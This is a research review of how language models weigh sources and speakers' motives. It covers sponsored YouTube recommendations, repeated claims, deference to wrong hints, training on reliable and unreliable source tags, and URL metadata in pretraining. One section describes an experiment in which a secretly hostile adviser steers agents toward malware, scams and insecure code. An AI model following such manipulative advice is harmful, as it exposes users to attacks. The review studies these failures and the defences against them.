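Psychologists call the ability to judge how far to trust what other people communicate *epistemic vigilance*. Wu and colleagues distinguish vigilance about competence (whether the speaker knows the answer) from vigilance about motives (whether the speaker is trying to help). To test vigilance about motives, they compared language models with a rational model by Kerem Oktar and colleagues. The rational model applies Bayes' rule, like the earlier example of the paid author, but derives the chance that someone will make a claim from what that person stands to gain.

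The model begins with a speaker who considers what the listener will do after hearing something. Each action *a* has a payoff L(a) for the listener and S(a) for the speaker. The speaker combines them according to λ, a measure of benevolence that runs from 0 for a purely selfish speaker to 1 for a purely altruistic one:

J(a) = λ L(a) + (1 − λ) S(a)

The speaker expects a trusting listener to take action *a* with probability π(a | u) after hearing the utterance *u*. Utterances that lead to a higher combined payoff are more likely:

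P(u) ∝ exp(β Σₐ J(a) π(a | u))

A larger β means that the speaker chooses the best utterance more consistently. The vigilant listener knows that speakers behave like this and reasons backwards from the utterance to the payoff L:

P(L | u) ∝ P(u | L, S, λ) P(L) P(S) P(λ)

If the listener is unsure how much the speaker would gain or how benevolent the speaker is, the listener adds up the results for each possibility.

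Suppose someone recommends the water filter. A working filter is worth 1 to the buyer and a useless one costs the buyer 1. The buyer gives it a 0.3 chance of working and is expected to buy only after a recommendation. With β = 2, the buyer's belief after the recommendation should be:

| Speaker | No commission | Commission worth 3 to the speaker |
|---|---|---|
| Friend (λ = 0.8) | 0.68 | 0.50 |
| Stranger (λ = 0.2) | 0.39 | 0.30 |

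A stranger on this commission would recommend almost any filter, so the buyer learns nothing from the recommendation. The friend's recommendation is still some evidence that the filter works, because the friend would be reluctant to sell the buyer a useless one even for the money.

### From invented scenarios to real sponsorships

Wu and colleagues first had GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, both from 2024, play a game in which they estimated the difference between the numbers of blue and yellow circles in an image. A second player, controlled by the same model, got a harder image with the same correct answer. After making a guess, the second player saw either the first player's advice or, by "spying", the first player's actual estimate. Like people, both models moved their guess further towards a spied estimate than towards advice. They also moved further when the players shared rewards than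 when they competed.

However, the instructions stated that advice need not be honest and that spying always revealed the other player's real answer, so the models did not have to work out why advice deserves less trust. Reasoning step by step made the models more trusting, and in three of four cases they moved more than 60% of the way to the other player's number. People moved 34% of the way for advice and 37% for spied answers.

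The next experiment covered decisions about getting a credit card, taking a drug and buying a house. In each, one of four people recommended an option and stood to gain one of four amounts. For the credit card, the people ranged from a stranger to a romantic partner, and the referral bonus from $0 to $1,000. Ten language models rated the quality of the option for all 16 combinations. They separately rated how much each person cared about the listener and how attractive each payment was. Wu and colleagues put the ratings of care and payment into the rational model and correlated its predictions with each language model's ratings of the option.

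Correlations with the rational model were 0.91 for GPT-4o, 0.88 for Llama 3.3-70B, 0.85 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 0.79 for Gemini 2.0 Flash. These four models correlated more strongly with human judgments, at 0.92 to 0.94. Three smaller models had correlations with the rational model of 0.29 to 0.61. The reasoning models o1 and o3-mini reached about 0.7, and DeepSeek-R1 averaged 0.33. DeepSeek-R1's correlation was 0.79 when the recommendation was addressed to the model itself, but −0.14 when a user described the recommendation and asked for help.

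A high correlation shows that a model's discounts follow the right pattern, but they could still be too large or too small. The test also made the relevant facts obvious, since each model rated all 16 combinations in one conversation, and only the speaker and the payment changed between them.

Real advertisements contain more than a speaker and a payment. Wu and colleagues took 300 sponsored segments from YouTube videos and had GPT-4o replace the brand names with generic descriptions, so that the models could not rely on prior knowledge of the products. Three models rated the product, the value of the deal to the YouTuber, and how much the YouTuber cared about viewers, giving each rating in a separate conversation. In a second round, the researchers added a sentence telling the models to consider why the channel was recommending the product and to pay attention to its intentions and incentives.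 The table gives correlations with the rational model, averaged over four versions of the prompt.

| Model | Invented scenarios | Real sponsorships | Real sponsorships, with motives stressed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.91 | 0.04 | 0.21 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.85 | 0.11 | 0.23 |
| Llama 3.3-70B | 0.88 | 0.05 | 0.10 |

The added sentence improved results for all 12 combinations of model and prompt, eight of them by a statistically significant amount. The best result was 0.31, for GPT-4o, so the rational model accounted for about 10% of the variation in its ratings. Asking GPT-4o instead what the speaker was trying to achieve helped only when it reasoned before answering, and asking whether the recommendation might be biased helped less than naming intentions and incentives.

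Wu and colleagues suggest that the extra material in real transcripts distracts the models. Correlations were mostly higher for the shortest quarter of the transcripts than for the longest quarter. With one version of the prompt, GPT-4o's correlation was 0.39 for the short transcripts and zero for the long ones. But six of the 24 correlations in this comparison are zero to at least 14 decimal places, which looks more like a failed fit than a finding about the models.

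The low correlations also do not show that the models took the advertisements at face value. Every speaker in the 300 videos was paid, whereas payments in the invented scenarios varied from nothing to a large sum. A model that marked down every sponsored product by the same sensible amount would have a correlation near zero. Sponsors' messages also contain real information about products, which the rational model leaves out but the language models may reasonably have used. A comparison with unpaid recommendations of the same products would show whether the models discount sponsorship at all, but Wu and colleagues did not include one.

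### Which sources models believe

Later studies varied who made a claim rather than what the speaker stood to gain. In *Whose Facts Win?*, Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026) gave 13 open models two tables with conflicting facts about an invented person, place or product. They measured how much each answer's probability changed when they attributed the tables to invented sources. The models generally favoured government sources most, then newspapers, then individuals and social media users. They also favoured newspapers with a larger circulation and social media users with more followers.

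Repetition could reverse this order. When a social media user's table appeared twice, all 13 models favoured it over the government's version, and their preference shifted by 30 percentage points on average. When two different users each supplied the same table, the shift was 34 points. When the researchers listed both users above a single table, which provides the same support without repeating the text, the shift was only 6 points. The models were responding mainly to the repeated text, like the learner in the earlier example that believed a claim more with every copy of an advertisement.

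An instruction to assess credibility and ignore simple repetition weakened this effect but usually did not restore the original order. Finetuning worked better. Schuster and colleagues trained Gemma-3-4B to give the same answers with and without repetition, and combined this with a prompt about credibility. The combination reduced the effect of repetition by about 79% on conflicts between government claims and unattributed ones, even though neither type of source had appeared in the finetuning data.

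A model can favor information from governments and newspapers without distinguishing reliable newspapers from unreliable ones. Ashkinaze, Kurek and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Information Discernment in Large Language Models*, using 132 real news sites. They asked a model a question with a numerical answer, such as what percentage of Americans thought of God as a judge in 1973. Then they told it that a named site gave a particular figure, either the true answer or that answer multiplied by a third, a half, two or three, and asked again. Over nearly 670,000 trials with 13 models, the newest of which was GPT-5, the models moved toward the site's figure only slightly more when the site was reliable. A site's popularity had about twice as much influence as its reliability, though both effects were small.

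Newer and larger models were better at moving towards more accurate figures, but no better at favouring reliable sites. The two studies are consistent if models respond more to how official or well known a source is than to its track record. Ashkinaze and colleagues found that simple instructions, such as asking a model to rate the source's reliability before reconsidering its answer, improved its use of sources.

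When a prompt states how reliable a source is, some models use that information and others ignore it. Ravikiran and Vohra (2026), in *When Models Defer to Wrong Answers*, asked four models multiple-choice questions, then asked again after adding that someone had chosen a particular wrong option. The models abandoned a correct answer for the wrong one 41.1% of the time when told that "a subject expert" had chosen it, compared with 12.5% when told that "most people" had. Deferring to the expert may be reasonable, because the models answered only 43% to 59% of the questions correctly without any hint, and an expert could well do better.

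In another condition, the hint came from a source that was supposedly right 20%, 50% or 90% of the time. Gemma-4-31B switched from a correct answer to the source's wrong one in 1%, 9% and 59% of cases. Qwen3-32B switched in 26% to 28% of cases whatever the stated reliability, and GPT-5.4 in 7% to 10%. Gemma came closest to what the stated reliability justified. It still lost more correct answers to the "90%" source than the other two models did, because the researchers made every hint from that source wrong.

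These experiments mostly concern whether a source is likely to be right. A salesman who knows his product well can still mislead customers about it, so a model that handles reliability well might still handle motives badly.

### Missing the motive or failing to apply it

The models in the YouTube experiment were told that they were reading advertising. The prompt for rating a product called the excerpt a "sponsor message", and many of the messages openly thank a sponsor. The sentence about motives improved the results without adding any facts about the video. This suggests that the models had enough information to recognize the motive but failed to take it into account. They might still have misjudged its strength, since knowing that a company paid a YouTuber does not show how much the payment affected the recommendation.

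Pradhan and Goley (2026), in *Trust, but Don't Verify*, found a similar gap for a different kind of flaw. They gave six models a workplace conversation in which four sources disagreed about a number, such as the share of customers a company retains. One source supported its estimate with an impossible statistic, a margin of error 50 to 60 times too narrow for the sample. When asked to review that claim alone, the models identified the specific flaw at least 95% of the time. But in the conversation, the impossible statistic influenced their estimates nearly as much as a valid one.

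Some models noticed the problem but did not discount the source. In the customer example, Claude Opus 4.5 questioned the statistic in its written reasoning in 15% of cases, and it still endorsed the source in 65% of those. In the other 85% of cases, its written reasoning showed no sign that it had recognized the flaw.

Pradhan and Goley trained probes on two of the models to distinguish valid from impossible statistics in one subject area, then tested them in another. When a claim appeared alone, the probes separated the two kinds well, with average scores of 0.87 and 0.88, where chance is 0.5. In the four-source conversation, the scores fell to 0.52 and 0.56. The general signal that a statistic was impossible had largely disappeared, although the test could have missed signals specific to each subject. Kwon's models, by contrast, clearly represented the sender's wishes just before ignoring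 them. A model can therefore fail to discount a bad claim either because it does not use its assessment of the claim or because it never makes one when the prompt contains several sources.

Telling the models to check the statistics did not fully solve the problem. Pradhan and Goley conclude that their prompts produced blanket scepticism, because models that gave less weight to impossible statistics also gave less weight to valid ones. That conclusion is slightly overstated for the strongest models. When GPT-5.4 had a checklist of the exact errors to look for, the weight it gave to a source with impossible statistics fell from 0.48 to 0.26, while the weight it gave to a source with valid ones fell only from 0.58 to 0.54.

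*Under the Influence* deals with motives more directly. Six models from 2026 carried out tasks with an adviser that was secretly either helpful or hostile. The models had to find a safe download among websites containing malware, choose the best of four online listings while avoiding a scam, or accept the one code change out of four that fixed a security flaw. They succeeded about 71% of the time without advice, about 31% with a hostile adviser, and 91% with a helpful one. There were only 24 tasks, but all six models did substantially worse with the hostile adviser.

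The researchers asked the models to rate the advised action from −1 to 1. The average rating was −0.47 for hostile advice and 0.54 for helpful advice. So when asked, the models could usually tell that a suggestion was bad. But they were rating the action, and a model could rate an action as harmful without inferring that the adviser was hostile.

Warning the model that the advice might be manipulative raised success with the hostile adviser by 18 points. A more elaborate system raised it by 36 points. This system asks the model, in separate conversations, which action the adviser wants, how good that action is and what the model would do without advice. It then updates its trust in the adviser with a version of Bayes' rule, and follows the advice only if that trust exceeds the model's estimated success rate without advice. Trust starts at 0.5, and one piece of advice with the average rating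 for helpful advice raises it only to 0.57, so the system would still reject that advice if the model succeeds 71% of the time alone.

With this system, the models succeeded about 67% of the time with a hostile adviser and 74% with a helpful one, close to the 71% they managed with no adviser. The system protected them mostly by making them ignore advice, so they lost most of the benefit of good advice. The simple warning also lowered their success rate by 16 points when the adviser was helpful. Bayesian discounting would have kept more of the benefit of good advice, because it reduces trust only in advisers who deserve less.

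In these experiments, models generally judged a claim or an adviser's suggestion more accurately when asked to assess it separately. Training documents rarely come with such a request, so if models discount persuasion during training, they would usually have to do it without being asked.

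## Training on sources that proved reliable or unreliable

During ordinary training, a language model can pick up which sources have been reliable, and then learn more from new statements that seem to come from them. Krasheninnikov, Krasheninnikov and colleagues showed this in *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources* (2024), whose first version, in 2023, was called *Meta- (out-of-context) learning in neural networks*. They knew of no earlier study of how a statement's apparent correctness affects the way a model learns it.

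They say a model *internalizes* a statement if it treats the statement as true when answering related questions. Suppose a training document places the Eiffel Tower in Rome. A model that has internalized this will send a traveller from London to Rome to see the tower, while one that has only memorized the sentence could recite it and still send the traveller to Paris.

The researchers' motivating example compares Wikipedia with 4chan, an anonymous message board. Knowing what a Wikipedia article says helps a model predict many other documents, usually more than knowing what a 4chan post says. A model might therefore come to internalize Wikipedia's statements more readily, including those that nothing else in the training data confirms. To test this, the researchers built two artificial sources whose reliability they controlled.

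### Two stages of finetuning

The main experiment used the 2.8-billion-parameter version of Pythia, an open model. The data covered 4,000 famous people, half men and half women, with six questions about each: gender, date of birth, date of death, region, occupation and nationality. The researchers replaced each person's name with an *alias*, a random string of characters, so a question might read "What did xyz do?" They also gave older dates only as a century or decade, because an exact birthday could identify the person on its own.

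Other training documents, called definitions, link an alias to a name. Each consists of a tag followed by the alias and the name, as in "qwerty xyz Cleopatra". The tag, which stands for the source, is a random six-character string, so the model cannot know anything about it from pretraining. Definitions and questions are always separate documents, so the model never has a definition in its prompt when it answers a question and has to rely on what it learned in training.

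In the first stage, only one of the two tags is reliable. The reliable tag introduces xyz as Cleopatra, and the question-answer pairs accordingly describe xyz as a queen who lived in Egypt and was born in the 1st century BC. The unreliable tag introduces abc as Socrates, but the answers describe abc as a king who lived in the UK and died in the 19th century. Only the reliable tag's definitions help the model predict the answers.

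The second stage contains only definitions, for people and aliases that were absent from the first. For example, the model has never seen the alias bgn before this stage, and "king" is a good guess at what bgn did because the data contain many royals. The second stage defines bgn as Darwin, with the reliable tag. If the model internalizes this, its answer should change to "scientist". The second stage also defines another new alias, qwe, as Marie Curie, but with the unreliable tag. If the model has learned to discount that tag, its answer about qwe should stay at "king".

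The full design included several comparison groups:

| Stage | Group | People | Training documents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Reliable tag | 1,000 | True definitions and five questions each |
| 1 | Unreliable tag | 1,000 | False definitions and five questions each |
| 1 | No definition | 400 | Five questions each, using the alias |
| 1 | Real name | 400 | Five questions each, using the name |
| 2 | Reliable tag | 320 | Definitions only |
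| 2 | Unreliable tag | 320 | Definitions only |
| 2 | New tag | 320 | Definitions only |
| Test only | No training | 240 | None |

The model made 20 passes through the first stage's data and 10 through the second's. The researchers repeated the experiment with 20 random seeds, each with new aliases, new tags and a new assignment of people to groups, so the result can't depend on a particular string of characters.

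The second stage does not reward the model for treating the tags differently. It contains no questions, and the training loss measures only how well the model predicts the definitions. The model also predicted both kinds of definition almost equally well, so the smaller updates that come from text a model already predicts well cannot explain a difference here.

### What the model took from each tag

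For people in the first stage, the researchers tested the model on the one question they had kept out of training. Compared with its answers about people with no definition, true definitions made its answers more accurate and false definitions made them slightly less accurate. So the model had absorbed some of the false definitions even though this could hurt its predictions in training, probably because it associates words that occur together.

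After the second stage, the model answered questions about the new people more accurately if they had been introduced with the reliable tag. Krasheninnikov and colleagues describe such differences in learning as small but significant, and call the effect *implicit meta-learning*. Meta-learning means learning how to learn, and researchers usually produce it with special algorithms such as MAML, which searches for starting weights from which later training will generalize well. Here, ordinary next-token training in the first stage had produced weights from which the same kind of update taught the model more when the text carried the reliable tag.

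A more direct test used the question "What is the name of xyz?" and three variants. The model was less accurate overall, since it had never trained on questions of this form, but the gap between the two tags was wider.

In the second stage of this test, some definitions carried a third tag that the model had never encountered, and the model named those people *more* accurately than the people introduced by the reliable tag. If the first stage had taught the model to give more weight to the reliable tag, that tag should have led to higher accuracy than the new one. The model may mainly have learned to discount the unreliable tag, but that wouldn't explain why the reliable tag did worse than an unfamiliar one. The researchers have no explanation. When they combined the two stages into a single round of training, the reliable tag did better than the new one.

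The comparison between the reliable and unreliable tags is therefore sound, but it is less clear that the reliable tag's good record made the model learn more from text with that tag than it otherwise would have.

### When the effect grows and when it disappears

Real sources are rarely always right or always wrong, so the researchers varied how reliable the tags were. They made a fraction α of the reliable tag's definitions true and the same fraction of the unreliable tag's definitions false. The gap between the tags grew with α. At α = 0.5, where the tags carry no information, the model ignored them but still internalized definitions that agreed with the question-answer pairs more than definitions that contradicted them.

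At α = 0.95, the tag's record of reliability outweighed direct evidence about individual people. The model internalized false definitions with the reliable tag more than true definitions with the unreliable tag, even though it had trained on five answers about each person, which contradicted the false definitions.

The order of the words in a definition also mattered. In the naming test, the effect appeared only when the person's name came last, after the tag and the alias. When the alias followed the name, the model performed very poorly and showed no effect. This fits a weakness called the reversal curse, which also appeared when Lampinen and colleagues finetuned Gemini on fictional celebrities. When the order was alias, name, tag, the model showed no effect in the naming test and a weaker one on the ordinary questions, as one would expect if a source cue works mainly on the text that follows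 it.

The effect was stronger in larger models and first became noticeable in the Pythia model with 1 billion parameters. This may be partly because the task depends on general knowledge. A model that hasn't learned where Socrates lived cannot detect that a definition naming Socrates conflicts with an answer of "the UK". The effect also appeared in the larger GPT-Neo models and in Llama 2 with 7 billion parameters. The evidence from T5, which has a different architecture, is weak. Its accuracy fell during training in one version of the experiment, and it showed no effect in another version that used questions about films, books and other creative works.

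The researchers also varied the batch size, the number of documents that contribute to each update of the weights. Larger batches weakened the effect, and it almost disappeared when one batch held nearly the whole dataset. They also made the model worse at everything else, so the weaker effect is hard to attribute to one cause.

The effect does not require pretraining on ordinary text. In a simplified task, each alias stood for a number from 0 to 99, and a small network trained from scratch had to answer whether that number was in a list of eight. It showed a weak but highly significant effect over 50 runs. The effect also appeared in an image classifier, where the aliases were grids of handwritten digits and the tag was a row of black and white squares at the top of the picture. The classifier did much better on new grids that came with the reliable pattern, provided there were at least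 50 of them. The effect is evidently a fairly general result of this kind of training and does not require any understanding of authors.

### How it might work

One proposed mechanism is *gradient alignment*. The gradient of a document's loss is a list of numbers, one for each weight, and training moves the weights in the opposite direction to reduce the loss. If the model takes a small step of size η on a definition, the loss on a related question changes by approximately

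Δ(question loss) ≈ −η (g_definition · g_question),

where the dot multiplies the two gradients weight by weight and adds up the results. A definition therefore helps with a question to the extent that their gradients point the same way.

A hypothetical model has only two weights and is trained with a step size of 0.1. Its gradient is (1, 1) for the question "What did bgn do?", (2, 1) for the definition with the reliable tag, and (2, −1) for the definition with the unreliable tag. By the same approximation, a step on either definition lowers that definition's own loss by 0.5, so the model learns both equally well as text. But the loss on the question falls by 0.3 after the reliable definition and by only 0.1 after the unreliable one.

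Krasheninnikov and colleagues looked for this pattern in models that had finished the first stage but not started the second. For each new person, they computed the cosine similarity between the gradient of the definition and the gradients of the questions, which measures how closely their directions match. The similarity was higher for definitions with the reliable tag. The difference in learning was thus already present in the weights before the model trained on any of those definitions. The squared distance between the gradients, another measure, was either no different or larger for the reliable tag. The researchers think this is because that tag's gradients were also larger.

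These measurements nearly restate the effect, because training on a definition helps the model answer a question when their gradients align. They don't explain why the first stage produces the alignment. Earlier theoretical work found that training in small batches favours weights that make the gradients of different batches agree. Aligning a true definition with its questions would raise the training loss less than aligning a false one, so this tendency might mostly affect definitions with the reliable tag. The batch-size results fit that explanation but don't establish it, because performance also fell overall.

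Under the other proposal, *selective retrieval*, the difference comes from how the model answers questions. In the first stage, the model would store the two tags' definitions in slightly different ways and learn to retrieve the reliable tag's definitions when answering. It would then store new definitions alongside old ones with the same tag, and would continue to retrieve the reliable tag's definitions and neglect the other tag's.

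If the model checked an alias's tag before answering, its activations should contain information about that tag. The researchers trained linear probes on the activations for test questions, using people from the first stage. With the standard order of tag, alias and name, the probes could not identify which tag had introduced an alias, or even whether the alias had a definition. The probes succeeded when the alias came first and the tag second, but the effect occurs in both orders. In a 2024 summary of the work, Krasheninnikov calls the selective retrieval hypothesis "wrong / incomplete as stated".

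A failed linear probe is only moderate evidence, because the model could encode the information in a form that such a probe cannot detect. A revised version of the hypothesis also remains possible, in which the model retrieves definitions only from where it stores reliable ones, without representing which tag they had. Still, the evidence leans towards a difference that arises during learning, rather than one that arises when the model answers, where it would store both claims equally and use their sources to reject one.

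A simpler interpretation is that the tags acquire meanings. After the first stage, the model might treat the reliable tag as "is" and the unreliable tag as "is not", so that the second stage teaches it that bgn is Darwin and qwe isn't Curie. However, neither stage's loss requires the model to update its beliefs according to these meanings. When the researchers skipped the first stage and used the actual words "is" and "is not" as tags, the model internalized the "is" statements more than the "is not" statements in the naming test, but not when the questions were about facts such as the country where the person lived.

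The model might also have inferred that one source is reliable because this best explains the first stage's data. In *Out-of-Context Abduction*, Imran, Lamb and Atkinson (2025) tested whether models can explain what they observe using facts from earlier training, though they did not study the reliability of sources. They finetuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on descriptions of three invented chatbots, including Pangolin, which always replies in German. They then put examples of one chatbot's behaviour in the prompt and asked GPT-4o to name the chatbot. It could identify Pangolin but struggled with the other two.

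### Experiments with conflicting sources

In the second stage of the original experiment, only one source describes each person. Other researchers have made two sources contradict each other, which more closely resembles text on the web.

*Taken out of context* (2023) includes an experiment of this type with the largest GPT-3 model (175 billion parameters). In the training data, two fictional news sources, TechNews and BusinessNews, gave conflicting descriptions of each of 60 invented chatbots. For 40 of the chatbots, the data also included descriptions with no source attached, which matched one of the two. The researchers then asked the model about the other 20, for which it had seen only the conflicting descriptions.

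When TechNews had been right about all of the first 40, the model gave TechNews's version for 98% of the others. It did so 100% of the time when TechNews had been right 90% of the time, and 92% of the time when TechNews had been right 75% of the time. When both sources had been right half the time, the model gave TechNews's version in 60% of cases, with a standard deviation of 7 points between runs.

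These effects are substantial. The model was over 60 times the size of the main Pythia model, but the task was also easier because the model only had to recall a description. When the researchers asked it to *behave* as the more reliable source had described, early results were inconclusive. Krasheninnikov and colleagues define internalizing a claim as using it, so recalling a trusted source's words does not meet their definition.

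Li, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *Formality is Favored*, asked whether models have such preferences before an experimenter teaches them any. They invented 1,000 people with five facts each, such as a birthplace and an employer, and wrote two contradictory biographies of each person in different styles. After finetuning Llama 2 (7 billion parameters) on both versions, they counted how often it gave a higher probability to the facts written in one style than to those written in the other, with 50% meaning no preference.

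| Style compared | With | Preference for the first |
|---|---|---|
| Newspaper | Novel | 63.9% |
| Scientific report | Novel | 61.8% |
| Newspaper | Social media | 60.7% |
| Correct spelling | Poor spelling | 59.5% |
| Scientific report | Social media | 59.1% |
| Newspaper | Scientific report | 50.3% |
| Social media | Novel | 50.2% |

The model also learned faster from newspaper and scientific styles when there was no conflict. In Pythia models, the preference for newspapers over social media grew with model size. Novelists and reporters write for different purposes, so comparing newspapers with novels comes closer to testing authorial intent than random tags do. The preference for newspapers over novels varied widely between kinds of fact; it was 80.1% for birth dates and 55.0% for employers. When Li and colleagues worded the test statements like a novel, the average preference barely changed,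 but the figure for birth dates fell to 57.0% and the figure for university subjects rose from 63.7% to 83.5%.

Li and colleagues explain the preferences by consistency, and they tested this with an experiment similar to the two-stage one. They attributed contradictory biographies to two groups of made-up newspapers. For some of the people described, they added biographies in a neutral style that supported one group nine times as often as the other. The model came to prefer that group's claims about *other* people, for whom there was no additional evidence. When the two groups had equal support, it had almost no preference. The model could also learn a subtler cue. In that version, every biography cited the same newspaper, and only the volume number, below or above 1,000, indicated which claims had more support.

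The preference for newspapers over novels also changed with new evidence. It disappeared when neutral biographies supported both styles equally, and reversed when they supported the novels nine times out of ten. The preference therefore depended at least partly on which style the rest of the data agreed with, and was not a fixed rule that novels are fiction and deserve less belief. The original preference could plausibly have arisen in the same way during pretraining, but Li and colleagues did not test this.

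### Remembering when a fact was learned

Krasheninnikov's doctoral thesis at Cambridge, *Implicit capabilities of language models* (2025), combines the work on reliable sources with a second finding, that models retain information about when they learned something. It presents both as abilities that arise from standard training, although nobody trained the models for them.

Krasheninnikov, Turner and Krueger (2025) report the second finding in *Fresh in memory*. They divided 16,000 famous people, again under aliases, into six groups and finetuned a 1-billion-parameter Llama model on one group after another. Linear probes could then distinguish people in the first group from people in the last with about 90% accuracy, including people the probes had not been trained on. After further finetuning, the model could name the stage in which it had learned about a person with about 80% accuracy.

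The trace remained after 30 more passes through all the data in mixed order. The probes scored about 63%, where chance is 50%. When the researchers instead trained the model again on one earlier group alone, that group moved to the "most recent" position.

A record of when a model learned a fact could help it handle conflicting information, for instance by preferring the newer of two claims, but the experiments do not show a model doing this. A model can retain information about how it acquired a fact, but in the standard version of the first experiment, the failed probes for tags gave no sign that it retained the source.

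### Usefulness and motive

The tags in these experiments indicate whether a source's statements help to predict other text, regardless of the author's motive. An honest author who is always mistaken and an author who always lies would both get the unreliable tag, and a propagandist whose claims agree with the rest of the training data would get the reliable one.

A good record can completely hide a motive. Suppose 90% of the water filters on sale work, and a reviewer takes money to praise them all. The reviewer will be right 90% of the time, a rate that was enough for GPT-3 to side with TechNews in every case. But the praise, like the paid author's claim in the earlier example, is no evidence that any particular filter works. A model that judged sources only by how often they are right would trust this reviewer, when it should ignore the reviews.

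The other text may also be wrong. Krasheninnikov and colleagues hope that developers could use the effect to counter misinformation by teaching models which sources to trust. They also warn that it could reinforce common misunderstandings and conspiracy theories, since a claim repeated in many documents will make its sources look reliable. Krestnikov's results provide some support for this concern. Models of up to about 3 billion parameters were trained on both correct and false solutions, and the correct ones lost their small advantage when the models could learn which of several false rules applied to a problem.

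The setting is also very artificial. The first stage has only two sources, each with a unique label at the start of every definition, and in the main experiment the label perfectly predicts whether the definition is true. The aliases are meaningless strings, so the model has no prior beliefs that could conflict with a definition, and it trains on the same documents many times. Covert advertisements, like those in *CHASM*, have no such label. Krasheninnikov and colleagues list the lack of a test on realistic training data as a limitation. *Believe It or Not* (2025) used more natural documents, varied how credible they looked, and found little effect on what models learned.

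The experiments show that the training loss allows a model to learn more from one source than from another, even when it predicts both equally well. For that to happen in pretraining, documents would need a cue that appears consistently and early enough to affect how the model learns the rest of the page. For most web pages, the address of the site that published them could be such a cue.

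## Naming the source of each document in pretraining

*Metadata conditioning* means putting information about a document, such as its web address, next to its text during pretraining, usually in front. Web crawls record the address of every page, but developers normally discard it before training. Most researchers who keep it are trying to make the model faster to train or easier to steer, rather than to teach it which sources to trust. But the address also gives the model some information about who wrote a page, and often why, before the text begins.

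The idea goes back to *control codes*. In *CTRL*, Keskar, McCann and colleagues (2019) trained a 1.63-billion-parameter model on 140 gigabytes of text and began each training sequence with a code for its origin, such as Wikipedia, Books or Reviews. Given the opening "A knife", the model wrote a stabbing scene under the code for horror stories and a satisfied customer's comments under the code for reviews. Researchers can also compare how probable a text is under each code to estimate which part of the training data it most resembles.

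### What the model receives

Here is one short advertisement in four formats, with the label in bold:

| Kind of label | Training text | Label in the loss? |
|---|---|---|
| Web address | **URL: www.purejug.example** Our jug removes lead from tap water. | No |
| Quality score | **Quality Score: 3** Our jug removes lead from tap water. | No |
| Topic and format | **Topic: Home & Hobbies, Format: Spam/Ads** Our jug removes lead from tap water. | No |
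| Quality score at the end | Our jug removes lead from tap water. **Quality Score: 3** | Yes |

The quality score is a classifier's rating, from 0 to 5, of how educational a page is. Other classifiers assign each page one of 24 topics and one of 24 formats.

If the label comes first and researchers leave it out of the loss, the model can use it to predict the text but isn't trained to predict the label. Gao, Wettig and colleagues (2025), in *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training*, left it out because including it slightly lowered scores in early trials. If the label comes at the end, the model processes the text first and then has to predict the label.

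Developers also use labels in large models. *Step 3.5 Flash* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a model with 196 billion parameters that trained on text preceded by labels for its content type, language, domain and source. The loss included these labels for about 3.8 trillion tokens, then excluded them.

### Fewer tokens for the same scores

Gao and colleagues put the site's address, such as en.wikipedia.org, before each document for the first 90% of training. For the last 10%, which they call the cooldown, they left the addresses out so that the model would also work without them. They then averaged the model's accuracy on ten benchmarks, mostly of general knowledge and common sense.

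| Parameters | Training tokens | Ordinary training | With addresses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 600 million | 160 billion | 51.5% | 51.7% |
| 1.6 billion | 160 billion | 55.7% | 56.7% |
| 3 billion | 160 billion | 59.2% | 59.8% |
| 8 billion | 80 billion | 57.8% | 58.4% |

An ordinary model with 1.6 billion parameters needed 240 billion tokens to reach 56.7%, so training with the addresses took a third less data. Scores rise slowly late in training, so a gain of only one point corresponds to a large reduction in data.

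Each figure comes from a single run. Gao and colleagues estimated the random variation by repeating the last tenth of one run with different data. This gave a standard deviation of 0.1 points, which excludes any variation from the first nine tenths. The gain for the smallest model could therefore be noise. The gains for the 1.6-billion-parameter model are more convincing, at between 0.8 and 1.1 points on each of three collections of web text.

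The addresses helped just as much when Gao and colleagues replaced each one with a random string. Like the random tags in the experiments on reliable sources, these strings could get their meaning only from the documents that came with them. The benefit therefore seems to come from showing the model which documents belong together. Gao and colleagues suggest two possible explanations, and their results fit both. The model may learn to give priority to useful sources, which would resemble the source-dependent learning in those earlier experiments. Or it may simply become better at organizing what it learns, without distinguishing good sources from bad ones.

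Fan, Sabolčec and Jaggi (2025) compared different document labels in *URLs Help, Topics Guide*, training a 1.5-billion-parameter model on educational web pages. They labelled 90% of the documents and mixed in the other 10% without labels throughout training. With full web addresses as labels, the model needed only 60 billion tokens to match ordinary training on 100 billion. After 100 billion tokens, it averaged 47.8% on nine benchmarks, compared with 46.7% for ordinary training. Quality scores (46.6%) and topic and format labels (46.7%) did not noticeably speed up training, and adding quality scores to the addresses cancelled the addresses' benefit.

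They also tried Gao and colleagues' schedule, with a cooldown at the end, and it did no better than ordinary training. They suggest that differences in data, models and testing software could explain why their result differed from Gao's. Both groups found that addresses help, but how much they help evidently depends on details of the set-up.

Fan, Hashemi and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond URLs*, later got a different result for quality scores. The earlier, rounded scores had only three values because the collection contains only pages that score 3 or more. Scores at least ten times finer saved as much data as addresses did. With more detailed, free-form topic and format labels written by a language model, training on 80 billion tokens matched ordinary training on 100 billion. Rounded quality scores helped about as much when they were placed at the end of the document and included in the loss.

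An intent label that only separated advertisements from everything else would be coarser than the three-valued score that failed when placed at the start of documents. It might still teach a model something if the model had to predict it at the end of each document.

### Labels and the guess about the source

Without a label, a model has to infer the source from the text. Castillo, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Steerable by Design*, describe this with a simple formula for training data that come from several sources *s*:

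p(next token | text) = Σₛ p(next token | text, s) · p(s | text)

The first factor is the model's prediction given the source, and the second is the probability it assigns to that source. Suppose a price comes next with probability 0.8 in advertisements and 0.1 in reviews. A model that assigns probability 0.9 to an advertisement and 0.1 to a review gives a price a probability of 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.73. A model that assigns 0.5 to each gives it 0.45. A label supplies the source, so the model gets practice at predicting text from a given source but not at inferring the source.

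Higuchi and colleagues use a similar formula to explain why labels hurt their models on short prompts. Each of their 32 artificial grammars combines five choices, each between two sets of rules, so they could label some choices and leave the model to infer the rest. The table gives the share of openings that each model completed grammatically when given no labels at test time.

| Choices labelled in training | 5-token opening | 10 tokens | 25 tokens | 50 tokens |
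|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 81% | 83% | 82% | 83% |
| One | 80% | 82% | 88% | 86% |
| Three | 7% | 88% | 88% | 86% |
| All five | 0% | 74% | 83% | 82% |

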